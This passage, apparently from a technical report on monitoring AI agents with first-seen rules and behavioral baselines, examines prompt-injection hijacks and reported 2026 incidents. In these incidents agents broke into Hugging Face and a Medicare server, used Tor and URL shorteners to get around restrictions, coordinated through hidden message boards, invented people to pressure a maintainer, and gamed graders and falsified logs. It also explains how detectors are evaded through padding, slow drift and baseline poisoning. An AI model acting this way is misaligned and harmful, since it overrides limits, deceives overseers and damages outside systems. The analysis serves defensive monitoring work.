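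Tracking sources could still help when only an argument changes. In the bank-account fraud, the invoice agent copies the new account number from an email, so the system would send the update to review even if it had no list of account numbers. It would also send legitimate changes of bank to review.

The method also relies on the agent to report where each value came from, and a hijacked agent could report a false source. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these reports can't be fully trusted. Ordinary code could check some of the reports by searching the supplier database for the value the agent says it found there.

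### The missing test on real agents

A company could settle the first premise by giving each of its working agents its own first-seen rule, then counting the hijackings and harmless actions that trigger it. No research preprint from 2026 appears to describe such a test, but a security vendor or large company may have run one without publishing it as research.

Researchers have had trouble getting suitable data. Shavit had access to a company's logs, but they covered a single endpoint and varied too little to be useful. Zavrak plans to use logs of real attacks once they become available. The subject has also received little attention. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. Only about four dealt mainly with weaknesses in what agents do, such as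 the misuse of tools. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defenses by almost four to one.

Existing benchmarks can't easily fill the gap. Simulated attackers typically use invented addresses that appear in no harmless run, so a rule that flags first-time recipients would probably catch nearly all the attacks. The harmless runs are also a poor guide, because a few calls on an invented task can't show how often a real agent writes to someone new.

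Many of the recorded attacks are also out of date. In Shavit's main test, an agent using a 2024 model followed the planted instructions in nearly half of the attacked runs. A newer model, GPT-5.2, followed them in none of 20 runs of the same attack. To hijack current agents, attackers will need to disguise their instructions better, and they may also choose less conspicuous actions.

Such attackers may also adapt to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found only one that tested this. In their own experiment, they added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text, and one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3% because it had come to rely on the length of tool responses, which the attacker controls. Padding wouldn't get an attacker past a list of known recipients. The attacker would have to do the damage through a recipient already on it, which is easy if the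 goal is only to get a false invoice approved but hard if it is to steal a supplier list.

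## Do misaligned agents do things that are new to them?

Unlike a hijacking, misalignment often has no clear starting point in the agent's history. The cause may have been in the model since training, so the agent may misbehave in its first week, or behave well for a year because nothing has yet prompted it to misbehave. A novelty trigger can help only if the misconduct begins after the learning period and involves something the trigger tracks.

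### Four kinds of misconduct

| Kind of misconduct | What the invoice agent might do | Could a trigger fire in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Present from the first day | Mark some invoices as checked without opening the order | Only if the first instance comes after the learning period |
| A one-off break with past behavior | Copy the supplier database to an outside server after months of good work | Yes, if the software holds the action for review |
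| Misuse of familiar tools | Report 40 completed checks after making 25 | Almost never |
| Conduct that appears only under a rare condition | Look for a way around the login when the order database refuses access | Yes, if the agent responds with a new action |

Misconduct that is present from the start escapes the trigger if it occurs during the learning period. Suppose the invoice agent handles 20 invoices a day and skips the order check on a share p of them, which produces a sequence of calls that it never uses otherwise. If the invoices are independent, the chance that a learning period of L invoices contains no skipped check is

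(1 − p)^L

With NabaOS's one-day period, L is 20. An agent that skips one check in 100 then has an 82% chance of getting through the learning period without skipping any, in which case its first skipped check would raise an alert. For an agent that skips one in ten, the chance is 12%. With a 14-day period like Salesforce's, L is 280, and the chance for the agent that skips one in 100 falls to 6%. A longer learning period prevents some false alarms about occasional tasks, but it also makes misconduct more likely to be recorded as normal behavior.

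Training can establish such habits before anyone starts recording a history. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident gives an example. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files where the hidden copy was stored, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. A company that deployed the finished model would record the cheating as normal behavior.

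A novelty trigger works best for a one-off break with past behavior. Whether the alert comes in time depends on how many steps the harm takes. If the agent sends the whole supplier database in one call, an alert five minutes later is too late, and only software that holds the call can prevent the loss. If the agent first has to find a server, open an account there and test the connection, a reviewer could step in before any data leaves.

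A novelty trigger is least likely to catch an agent that misuses familiar tools. Researchers at Anthropic describe agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. A coding agent that can't get its program to pass a test could rewrite the test, using the same editor and folder it uses every day. An engineer could flag the first edit to each test file, but coding agents often have good reasons to edit tests.

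Comparing an agent's report with its action history can still expose some of this misconduct, without any measure of novelty. If the invoice agent reports 40 checks and the log contains 25 order lookups, the report is false. This works only if the agent can't alter the log. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to deceive an automated grader. They also tried to falsify the record of their tool calls, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

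### Conduct that waits for a rare condition

Some misconduct happens only in particular situations. By the formula above, the trigger is more likely to catch this kind, because a rare situation probably won't arise during the learning period. An agent that misbehaves on one invoice in 1,000 has a 76% chance of getting through even a 14-day period without doing so. But the trigger won't fire if the agent then misbehaves through familiar actions, such as writing a false report with its usual tools.

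The OpenAI incident shows how specific the condition can be. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some may be impossible. Agents began exchanging messages through a service OpenAI had provided for another purpose, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

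A baseline built from solvable tasks would contain little of this conduct, so the trigger would be more likely to flag it as new, but the baseline would also give the operator false confidence that the agent was safe. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. A clean history from customer use is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a bare test environment.

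The engineer could also watch for the condition itself. A trigger that tracks tool responses might fire when the order database refuses access for the first time, before the invoice agent has done anything wrong. The drawback is false alarms, because software returns new error messages all the time and most agents deal with them honestly.

### Test runs with no past

In 2026, several organizations published reports of agents that misbehaved without an outsider steering them. The agents were in training, testing or internal use, and those involved in the most serious incidents lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have. None of the organizations tested a novelty trigger on these agents, so any claim about whether one would have fired is an inference.

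The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. The most serious came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. An agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

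Each run was a separate attempt at the challenge, so the agent presumably had no history from before the run. A trigger that becomes active only after 200 calls or 24 hours might not have been active when the misconduct began. Pooling history from earlier runs would have avoided the wait. But AISI had allowed agents internet access to download tools, so the pooled history might well have included downloads from GitHub, which would have made the domain familiar.

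But the type of action was probably new. Downloading a program from GitHub is different from creating an account there, proposing a change or messaging a stranger. A trigger that separated reading from writing could have fired when the agent created its first account, well before the maintainer had to judge the code. It would need a log of what the agent did on the site, since a list of domains would look the same whether the agent was reading or writing.

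AISI found the incident on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes and stopped the evaluation within an hour, but the unsanctioned behavior had started on July 25. A rule that flags first-seen destinations or types of connection could also have caught this, and so could a signature for Tor, because Tor is well known. Because the alert came from a side effect of the misconduct, an agent that didn't need Tor might have gone on for longer.

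### First events before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents in OpenAI's incident left a much longer trail of actions. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of the events involved Artifactory, a program that let agents download software packages without using the internet directly. OpenAI's timeline records when agents first used it in various ways. The last column gives the time from each event to July 11, when an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server.

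| Date in 2026 | First known event | Time before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to Artifactory | 82 days |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a request there for other agents to read | 59 days |
| May 26 | Agents use Artifactory to reach outside websites | 45 days |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access and create two accounts | 14 days |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again after OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory | 3 days |
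| July 9 | Agents upload files to an outside account with leaked credentials | 34 hours |

A trigger could plausibly have fired on the first row. Agents were meant to fetch packages from Artifactory, so a baseline of which services they used, and whether they read or wrote, would have consisted almost entirely of downloads. There are few combinations of service and read or write, and harmless new ones should be rare. A trigger based only on tool names would probably have missed all of this, because the agents' tools included a command line, which can run many different actions under one tool name.

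These dates make the trigger look more useful than it would have been. OpenAI chose the events afterwards, knowing what they led to. Many belonged to separate training and test runs, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on May 26 was connected to the July intrusion. The early events were warnings that agents had started to misuse Artifactory, but a reviewer in April would have seen only a stray file.

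The trigger's response would also have depended on whose history it used. Each run had its own isolated environment, so a single run's history would have been nearly empty. Many runs shared one set of Artifactory credentials, so a history tied to those credentials would have combined the actions of all their agents. The first write would have stood out in that shared history in April, but by June there would have been so many writes that another message looked routine.

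The research model behind most of the intrusion had also been in training while the message board and the route to the internet existed. It may have learned to use such channels before its July test began, so its misconduct was arguably present from the first day. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, agents made a new message board by writing messages as folder names. Creating a folder takes a different kind of request from writing a file, so this might have counted as new again.

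OpenAI received alerts before the intrusion. On June 27, a security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network for open connections. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, staff found the unauthorized account and took the system offline. They allowed cybersecurity tests to resume two days later. On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity led to the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face the next day.

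Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted detection, including its anomaly detection, first revealed the attack. The company disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. To Hugging Face, the agents were ordinary intruders, and its monitoring could compare their activity with the normal behavior of its own systems. OpenAI had no stable baseline for comparison because its researchers kept starting new kinds of runs.

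OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and believes the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Most of the first events in the table came even earlier. But a reviewer learns far more from an alert about an agent's written plan to break in than from a note that an agent has written a file for the first time.

### A new website that suited the task

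The Medicare case is harder for a novelty trigger. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in the early hours of June 19. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a website where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, publishes statistics.

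The agent found that it could make the site's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records or personal information.

This agent was also in an internal training or evaluation run, so it probably had little history of its own. The website may well have been new to it, but its task called for visiting it. A reviewer who saw only that an agent researching medical spending had opened a Medicare statistics page would have approved the visit immediately.

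The problem was in the content of the requests. Comparing them with normal requests to that page might have revealed instructions where a year or a type of treatment belonged, but an agent on its first visit has no earlier requests to compare. The earlier failure at the other institute might have been a better signal. A trigger that tracks responses could have fired the first time a research agent kept trying after a refusal, though agents also retry for innocent reasons.

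OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, almost eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It notified Services Australia on September 10. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Even a slow novelty trigger could have flagged the breach weeks before the review, but someone would have had to find that alert among many others. If one run in 10,000 visited a government website for the first time, a billion runs would produce 100,000 alerts.

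### Ordinary websites used in the wrong way

Less serious misconduct can look even more like normal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four types of action the company had observed in Claude. All had minimal real-world effects, though some involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic withheld details to protect the organizations concerned, so outsiders can't check whether the agents had used those sites before.

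In one type of misconduct, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A trigger that tracks domains would have fired, if at all, when Claude opened the site, and a reviewer would have had no reason to object at that point. If the trigger treated submitting a form as a separate action, it could have fired just before the click. It would also have had to hold the submission for review, because that one click completed the misconduct.

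Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. As in the Medicare case, the tool and the site may both have been ordinary. In other cases it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. If it used a new token, a check against a list of known credentials could have flagged the first use, but that check would not have detected a workaround that needed no token.

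The last type involved URL shorteners, services that turn a long web address into a short one. Claude used them to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The first request to a shortener would be new and could fire a trigger. After that, the shortener would be a known domain, and the agent could reach any page through it without another alert. The engineer can close this gap by logging both the address the agent requested and the address where the short link ends up.

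An earlier Anthropic investigation gives an idea of how much harmless activity a check on destinations can flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

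A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic identified that set in August and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

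That is 2.3 million flagged transcripts for each serious incident. A first-seen rule would flag fewer, because it ignores addresses that an agent has already used and because the search deliberately covered many runs unrelated to cybersecurity. Even if the rule flagged only one in a thousand of those transcripts and still caught all four incidents, reviewers would face 2,300 alerts per incident. People couldn't review that many at a reasonable cost, though an AI model might.

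*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic now uses to stop some of this conduct. It detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier needs no history, so it can work on an agent's first call, when a novelty trigger would have no earlier actions to compare with.

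Misaligned agents probably do something new less often than the incidents suggest. Nearly all of the incidents involved outside systems, where security tools check for unusual connections and other organizations can notice an intrusion. Neither of these would catch an agent that falsifies a report inside its own company, so misuse of familiar tools is probably underrepresented.

### When copies misbehave alike

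Comparing an agent with its peers can make up for a bad baseline when the fault is peculiar to that agent, such as a badly written instruction. If one invoice agent has skipped checks since its first day and nineteen others never do, the comparison reveals the problem even though the agent's own history doesn't. But a company's agents are often copies of the same model, so they would all share any fault in the model, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

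A rare condition can also affect every copy at once. Suppose all twenty invoice agents use the same order database, and it starts rejecting their logins. If the model tends to look for a way around a blocked login, all twenty may do so within the hour, and each will look normal compared with the others. A first-seen rule for the whole group would raise an alert for the first agent, but not for the other nineteen if the software had already added the action to the group's history.

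Agents can also learn misconduct from one another. OpenAI attributes its incident partly to messages between agents, which led the agents that read them to depart from their assigned goal. It also found cases in training where an agent came across notes other agents had left in shared infrastructure and inferred that it could use the same service to collaborate with them.

Suppose 40% of agents with a cheating teammate cheat too, compared with 2% of other agents, and a peer comparison flags anything that fewer than 10% of an agent's peers do. The comparison would flag a cheating agent if none of its peers had a cheating teammate, but not if all of them did. An engineer should therefore choose peers that can't see one another's work, although companies usually group agents by role, and agents in the same role are the most likely to work together.

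Comparing the agent with its own past could work better here. An agent that rarely cheated alone but starts cheating after watching a teammate has changed its behavior. A trigger could catch this change if the cheat required a new tool, file or sequence of calls, but it would miss a cheat made with familiar tools.

Agents can communicate through channels that nobody planned. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found OpenAI agents using a German wiki as a message board. In June the wiki's moderators started to remove the agents' pages, and an agent shared a workaround on a backup page in response. The first post to the wiki would have been a new action for any agent, but once many copies had posted there, a baseline pooled across their histories would have listed the wiki as a normal destination for agents of that kind.

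Comparing different models on the same task avoids some of this. In AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, as did one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. An engineer who compared Mythos 5 only with itself would have seen such actions in about a fifth of runs, but they were much rarer in the other models' runs. The nine runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

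Different models can influence each other in the same way if they share an environment. On July 19, agents running another OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, along with code for forging credentials with it. They used the key and code to regain administrator access.

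## How honest change and slow drift alter the baseline

The argument's third premise is that an agent's history is clean and stays representative of its work. An attacker can corrupt the history, and an ordinary update can make it unrepresentative. If the company moves the invoice agent to a newer model, the agent may start checking orders before suppliers, or opening attachments that the old model ignored. The trigger then compares the new model's actions with a history that the old model produced.

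### Harmless changes to models, tools and surroundings

A company may not know that its agent's model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers update a hosted model's weights, safety policies and servers without changing the address that customers' software connects to. An honest update can also do unintended harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which further training on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training. An engineer therefore can't assume that whatever an agent does after an update is fine.

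Tools change quickly too. Many agents get theirs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside developers publish packages of tools, known as servers. Liu, Hu and colleagues' *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed 515 servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools the servers started with and dropped another 22.1%. In August 2026, the public MCP registry held 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026).

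If a developer renames a tool, a first-seen rule fires even though the agent is doing the same job. It is worse when a tool keeps its name but starts to behave differently, because the rule doesn't fire. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test requests to 59 tools from 16 servers over eleven weeks. They kept every server at the same version, but seven of the tools changed their responses.

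Sometimes an agent has to do something new to finish an old task. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that an agent had already solved and changed something the solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. Each task could still be done, but only in a different way. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Agents that adapted poorly often repeated an approach that had already failed, so a novelty trigger would probably fire more often on the agents that adapted well.

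Pogorelec reports that in the Abnormal AI survey, about 76% of respondents said their organizations maintained baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half said they did so for AI agents. Two in five rated their organizations very or extremely effective at creating and maintaining agent baselines. These are self-assessments in a vendor's survey, so the true share could well be lower.

### How often to refresh a baseline

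AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent and then continuing to update the baseline. It suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing, and windows of a month or longer for stable ones. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It cites no measurements to support these intervals.

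The advice is hard to follow for the agents that need it most. Hirschberg (2026), who works for a security vendor, writes in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* that models, prompts and tools can change weekly or even daily. If so, an agent may change several times before its first baseline is complete.

The engineer must also choose between a fixed baseline, which becomes outdated as the work changes, and an adaptive one, which absorbs whatever the agent does, including harm that nobody has noticed. With a 30-day window, misconduct that began in March counts as normal by May.

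### A rise that a moving baseline absorbs

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 records a day. An alarm sounds when a day's count is more than 20% above the mean of the previous ten days. Then the count starts to grow by 3% a day.

| Day of growth | Records read | Ratio to the mean of the previous ten days | Ratio to the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,230 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 11 | 1,384 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
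| 30 | 2,427 | 1.17 | 2.43 |
| 60 | 5,892 | 1.17 | 5.89 |

The alarm never sounds, because the mean grows as fast as the count. Once all ten days in the window fall within the growth period, their mean is always about 85% of the current day's count, so the ratio of the count to the mean stays at about 1.17. An alarm that compared each day's count with the original 1,000 would sound on day 7.

A 30-day window would also catch this rise on day 7, but it has the same weakness when growth is slower. If the count grows by 1% a day, its ratio to the 30-day mean settles near 1.16, so the alarm never sounds, even though after a year the agent reads almost 38 times as many records. With the fixed reference, the alarm sounds on day 19. But if the company's business legitimately grows by 3% a month, that alarm would also sound every day from the seventh month on.

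Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that gradually switched from mostly reading data to mostly writing it and sending messages, without breaking any rule. A score comparing the agent's recent tool use with its own rolling history climbed to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 over the last 38 steps, although the drift continued. Another score, which instead used a frozen record of the first 50 steps, kept rising, to 0.217. The two scores use different formulas, so their values aren't comparable.

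The frozen score was also slow, taking about 200 steps of drift to reach Fernandez's alarm level of 0.20, and more than 700 when the same drift was spread over a longer run. An alarm on the rolling score could have sounded before the decline began. The simulation drew the agent's actions at random from changing probabilities, so it shows how the scores behave but not how real agents drift.

Even a fixed reference can miss drift that is small compared with ordinary variation. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually distorted the sensor readings of simulated robots and compared the resulting errors with those from before the distortion. Over a narrow range of drift speeds, the detectors went from almost never catching the drift to almost always catching it. Some drift made one fragile robot fall within about 25 steps, before any detector fired.

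### Why first-seen rules behave differently

A first-seen rule has no average that can gradually rise. If an agent starts writing to one new domain a week, each domain triggers an alert on its first use, so the slow pace doesn't reduce the number of alerts.

But each domain raises only one alert before it counts as known. It takes many unusual days to shift an average, but only one entry to change a list of known domains. If a reviewer approves the wrong domain, or nobody reads the alert, the list stays wrong until the entry expires. A first-seen rule would also miss the growth in the example above, because the agent keeps reading from the same database.

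### Learning only from what looks normal

An obvious compromise is to update the baseline with only the actions the detector accepts. Lane and Brodley (1998), in *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*, tested this on the commands that eight people typed on Unix computers over more than a year. In machine learning, "concept drift" means a change over time in what a model has learned to recognize, here a person's habits. The detector gets no signal about whether an unfamiliar pattern comes from the user or an intruder.

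Lane and Brodley built each user's profile from 1,000 commands and options. They then gave the detector up to 15,000 more from the same user, followed by 1,000 from another person standing in for an intruder. The table compares profiles that never changed with profiles that were updated from accepted activity whenever the match was getting worse. The ranges cover three different stand-ins.

| Profile after 15,000 commands and options | User's own activity accepted | Other person's activity detected |
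|---|---|---|
| User 2, never updated | 83% | 95% to 96% |
| User 2, updated | 97% | 26% to 53% |
| User 5, never updated | 81% | 5% to 50% |
| User 5, updated | 58% | 31% to 73% |

For user 2, updating cut false alarms but made the detector miss most of the other people's activity. For user 5, updating raised false alarms but helped the detector catch more of the other people's activity. The detector had rejected some of this user's new habits, so it never learned them, and its baseline narrowed over time. Lane and Brodley chose these cases to show the extremes, so the table can't show which outcome is typical. But it shows that a detector can't reliably use its own classifications to correct its baseline.

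### How far an outsider can move a baseline

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much damage an outsider can do to a baseline that is continually retrained. Their detector represents each web request as a point in a high-dimensional space. It treats a request as abnormal if it lies farther than a set radius from the average of past requests, and it recalculates that average after accepting a request.

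The outsider can send requests but can't alter anyone else's. Kloft and Laskov assume the worst case, in which the outsider knows exactly how the detector works and what it has learned. They ask how far the center can move toward a harmful request that the detector would currently reject. They measure this displacement, D, in radii.

If the detector remembers everything, each new request counts for less than the one before. With n requests at the start and i added by the outsider,

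D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If the detector keeps only n requests and replaces an old one each time, new requests never lose their influence. In the basic version of this detector, the worst case is then

D = i/n

With n at 1,000, moving the center by three radii takes at least 19,000 requests against unlimited memory but only 3,000 against limited memory. For five radii, the figures are about 147,000 and 5,000. With limited memory, dropping the oldest request or a random one gives the same straight-line growth on average, and dropping the one most similar to the new one doesn't prevent that growth either. Unlimited memory is much safer, but it adapts ever more slowly to honest change.

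These results assume that the outsider supplies all the new data. On a busy website, other visitors' requests pull the center back. Let ν be the outsider's share of the data. On average, the outsider pushes the center forward by ν/n radii per request, while innocent requests pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

The expected displacement never exceeds about 0.05 radii if the outsider has a 5% share, or 0.25 radii with a 20% share, however long the outsider continues.

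There is a complication. As the center moves, the detector starts to reject innocent requests, which then no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore cap the false-positive rate at α. If the rate exceeds the cap, the software reloads a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. The ceiling on the expected displacement becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than without the complication. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, because the software has to estimate its false-positive rate before it learns from the data.

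They also tested the theory on web requests recorded at a German research institute, using 20 kinds of known attack. Depending on the attack, the outsider would have needed to produce between 5.5% and about 15% of the traffic. For one attack, the predicted share was 15.2%, and in a simulation the attempt failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Such a large share could be very expensive to produce on a highly visible website.

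### Which assumptions fail for agents

The ceiling is reassuring mostly because the outsider supplies only a small share of the data. A website has many visitors, but an agent's history contains only its own calls, so once an attacker controls the agent, all of its new calls may serve the attacker. As the attacker's share ν approaches 1, the ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) grows without limit. The same problem arises when an agent's misconduct has no outside cause.

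The ceiling is more relevant when an outsider controls only part of what an agent reads. If one of the invoice agent's 20 daily invoices comes from a fraudster, the fraudster's share is 5%. But the ceiling applies to the average outcome, and with so few invoices the actual result could be well above it. The calculation also treats innocent requests as independent, while an agent's calls depend on earlier ones, so a single planted instruction can influence dozens of later calls.

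Kloft and Laskov also assume that innocent data always come from the same distribution, centered where the baseline started. After a model update, the agent's honest calls have a new center. These calls may look abnormal at first, and the false-positive cap then stops the baseline from adapting to them. The safe state that the software reloads describes the old model's behavior.

A first-seen list has no center to move. A single accepted entry changes it, and an agent can do harm through familiar tools and destinations without changing it at all. The formulas therefore give no guarantee for a novelty trigger. The practical advice to limit how much any one source can contribute to a baseline, and to stop learning when alarms suddenly increase, still applies.

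### Keeping a frozen reference

A company can run a frozen baseline beside an adaptive one, much as Sharif's draft pairs a 90-day baseline with a 24-hour one. An alert from the frozen baseline alone suggests slow change, while alerts from both suggest sudden change. But honest growth keeps triggering alerts from the frozen baseline until someone replaces it.

Replacing the reference can let drift back in. If the engineer resets it every month and accepts growth of up to 20% each time, the volume can grow almost ninefold in a year. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns self-modifying agents, proposes treating each replacement as a separate audited event. A "bridge test" compares the new reference with the old one on fresh data, and the losses permitted at each replacement add up to an explicit limit relative to the original reference.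 The same accounting could limit growth in an agent's activity, but someone has to choose the limit, and it covers only what the test measures.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for moving an agent to a new model. The company suspends the agent, discards its baseline, and reinstates the agent only after building and validating a new baseline. If that took as long as a 14-day learning period and the provider released a model every month, the agent would be idle almost half the time.

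Replaying old work may be cheaper. *RADE* (2026) suggests running successive versions of a system on a fixed set of requests and measuring how often their decisions differ. The company could give 200 old invoices to both the old and the new model, using copies of its tools that can't send or pay anything. Staff could then review any new tools or destinations before the new model goes live. The company would have to maintain the copies, and old invoices won't show how the model handles new kinds of work. The measure in *RADE* also misses changes in content when the type of decision stays the same.

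Hirschberg checks whether a change in behavior matches a recorded deployment in both timing and kind. In one example, an agent starts using a new access role two hours after a revision to its prompt. A prompt revision doesn't normally require new access, so the timing alone doesn't explain the change, and it needs investigation. The method requires a complete record of deployments, but silent updates by outside providers aren't recorded.

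### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum test looks for small differences that persist. Each day it adds the amount by which the count exceeds the expected level, after subtracting an allowance for ordinary variation, and it never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's count, μ is the expected level and k is the allowance. The alarm sounds when the total S exceeds a chosen limit. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in simulated robots, includes a slow drift. Detectors that look for single outliers miss it at first, but this kind of test is suited to catching it.

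For the agent that normally reads 1,000 records a day, the cumulative sum test could use an allowance of 50 and a limit of 300. If the count grows by 3% a day, the test raises an alarm on day 6, one day before the fixed 20% threshold would. At 1% a day, it raises an alarm on day 12, while the fixed threshold takes until day 19. If the count rises by 10% once and stays there, the test raises an alarm on day 7, but the fixed threshold never does. The test can work even with the ten-day mean as its expected level, because in the 3% example the count is about 17% above that mean every day.

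The same sensitivity causes false alarms. Suppose the agent honestly reads 1,200 records a day in the last week of each month. The count never exceeds the 20% threshold, but the cumulative sum passes its limit on the third day. The engineer has to model such cycles or allow more variation, and allowing more variation makes real drift harder to catch. For one of Hong's simulated robots, whose ordinary readings were noisy, simpler detectors had false-positive rates of 12% to 44% with almost no drift. A running total also can't help much when an agent does all its damage in a single call.

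### Learning only from reviewed actions

The software can wait for a person's judgment instead of relying on the detector's output. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector that learns from alerts that users have labeled as correct or false. The detector compares prompts with stored examples of unwanted ones. Each false alarm multiplies the weight of the example that caused it by 0.7, and each correct alarm multiplies it by 1.1. Before adopting an update, the software tests the old and new versions on the same data.

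Under this rule, two false alarms halve an example's weight, and eight correct alarms restore it. A useful check can therefore lose weight if harmless work often triggers it, much as Canale's discount suppressed rules in environments full of novelty. The detector also gets no labels for harm that raised no alert.

For a first-seen rule, the equivalent is to add a domain to the list only after someone has approved it. This would prevent a domain from becoming familiar when nobody has read its alert, as happens in NabaOS. But an unreviewed domain would raise an alert every time the agent used it, and a domain approved by mistake would still enter the baseline.

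If the reviewer is an AI model, its standards may drift too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes checking the model against a fixed set of labeled examples. Because the examples stay the same, a change in the model's scores on them means the model has changed. People have to label the set in advance, and it may not resemble the agent's later work.

### Letting old approvals expire

Approvals can expire after a set time. If the invoice agent's 140 supplier domains each need fresh approval every 90 days, reviewers get about 1.6 extra alerts a day, nearly all for suppliers they already know. If only unused domains expire, reviewers get fewer alerts, but a domain approved by mistake stays on the list for as long as the agent keeps using it.

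A change in the tool may be a better reason to ask the user for approval again. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander's tool for running commands on a computer. The new version also lets the agent choose which program interprets the command. Every old call still works, and a trigger based on tool names wouldn't fire, but the agent can now do things that the user never considered when approving the tool.

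Ameur and colleagues compared 565 pairs of successive releases from public MCP servers. They found at least 76 changes that kept old calls working but gave agents new control, for example over where data goes. Most of these changes came from a few servers. None of the eight products they examined appeared to ask for fresh approval when a tool's inputs widened, though they couldn't tell for two of them. They also counted how many approval requests different rules would have triggered for existing tools.

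| When the software asks for approval again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Some old calls no longer work | 617 |
| The inputs allow something they did not allow before | 645 |
| The inputs change in any way | 1,197 |
| The inputs or the description change in any way | 2,004 |

Ameur and colleagues propose the rule in the second row. It makes only 28 more requests than the rule in the first row, which would let the Desktop Commander update through. An engineer could apply the same idea to a novelty trigger by treating the first use of a new argument as a first-seen event. None of these rules would detect the tools in Chen and colleagues' test whose responses changed while their versions stayed the same.

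### Comparing agents as they change

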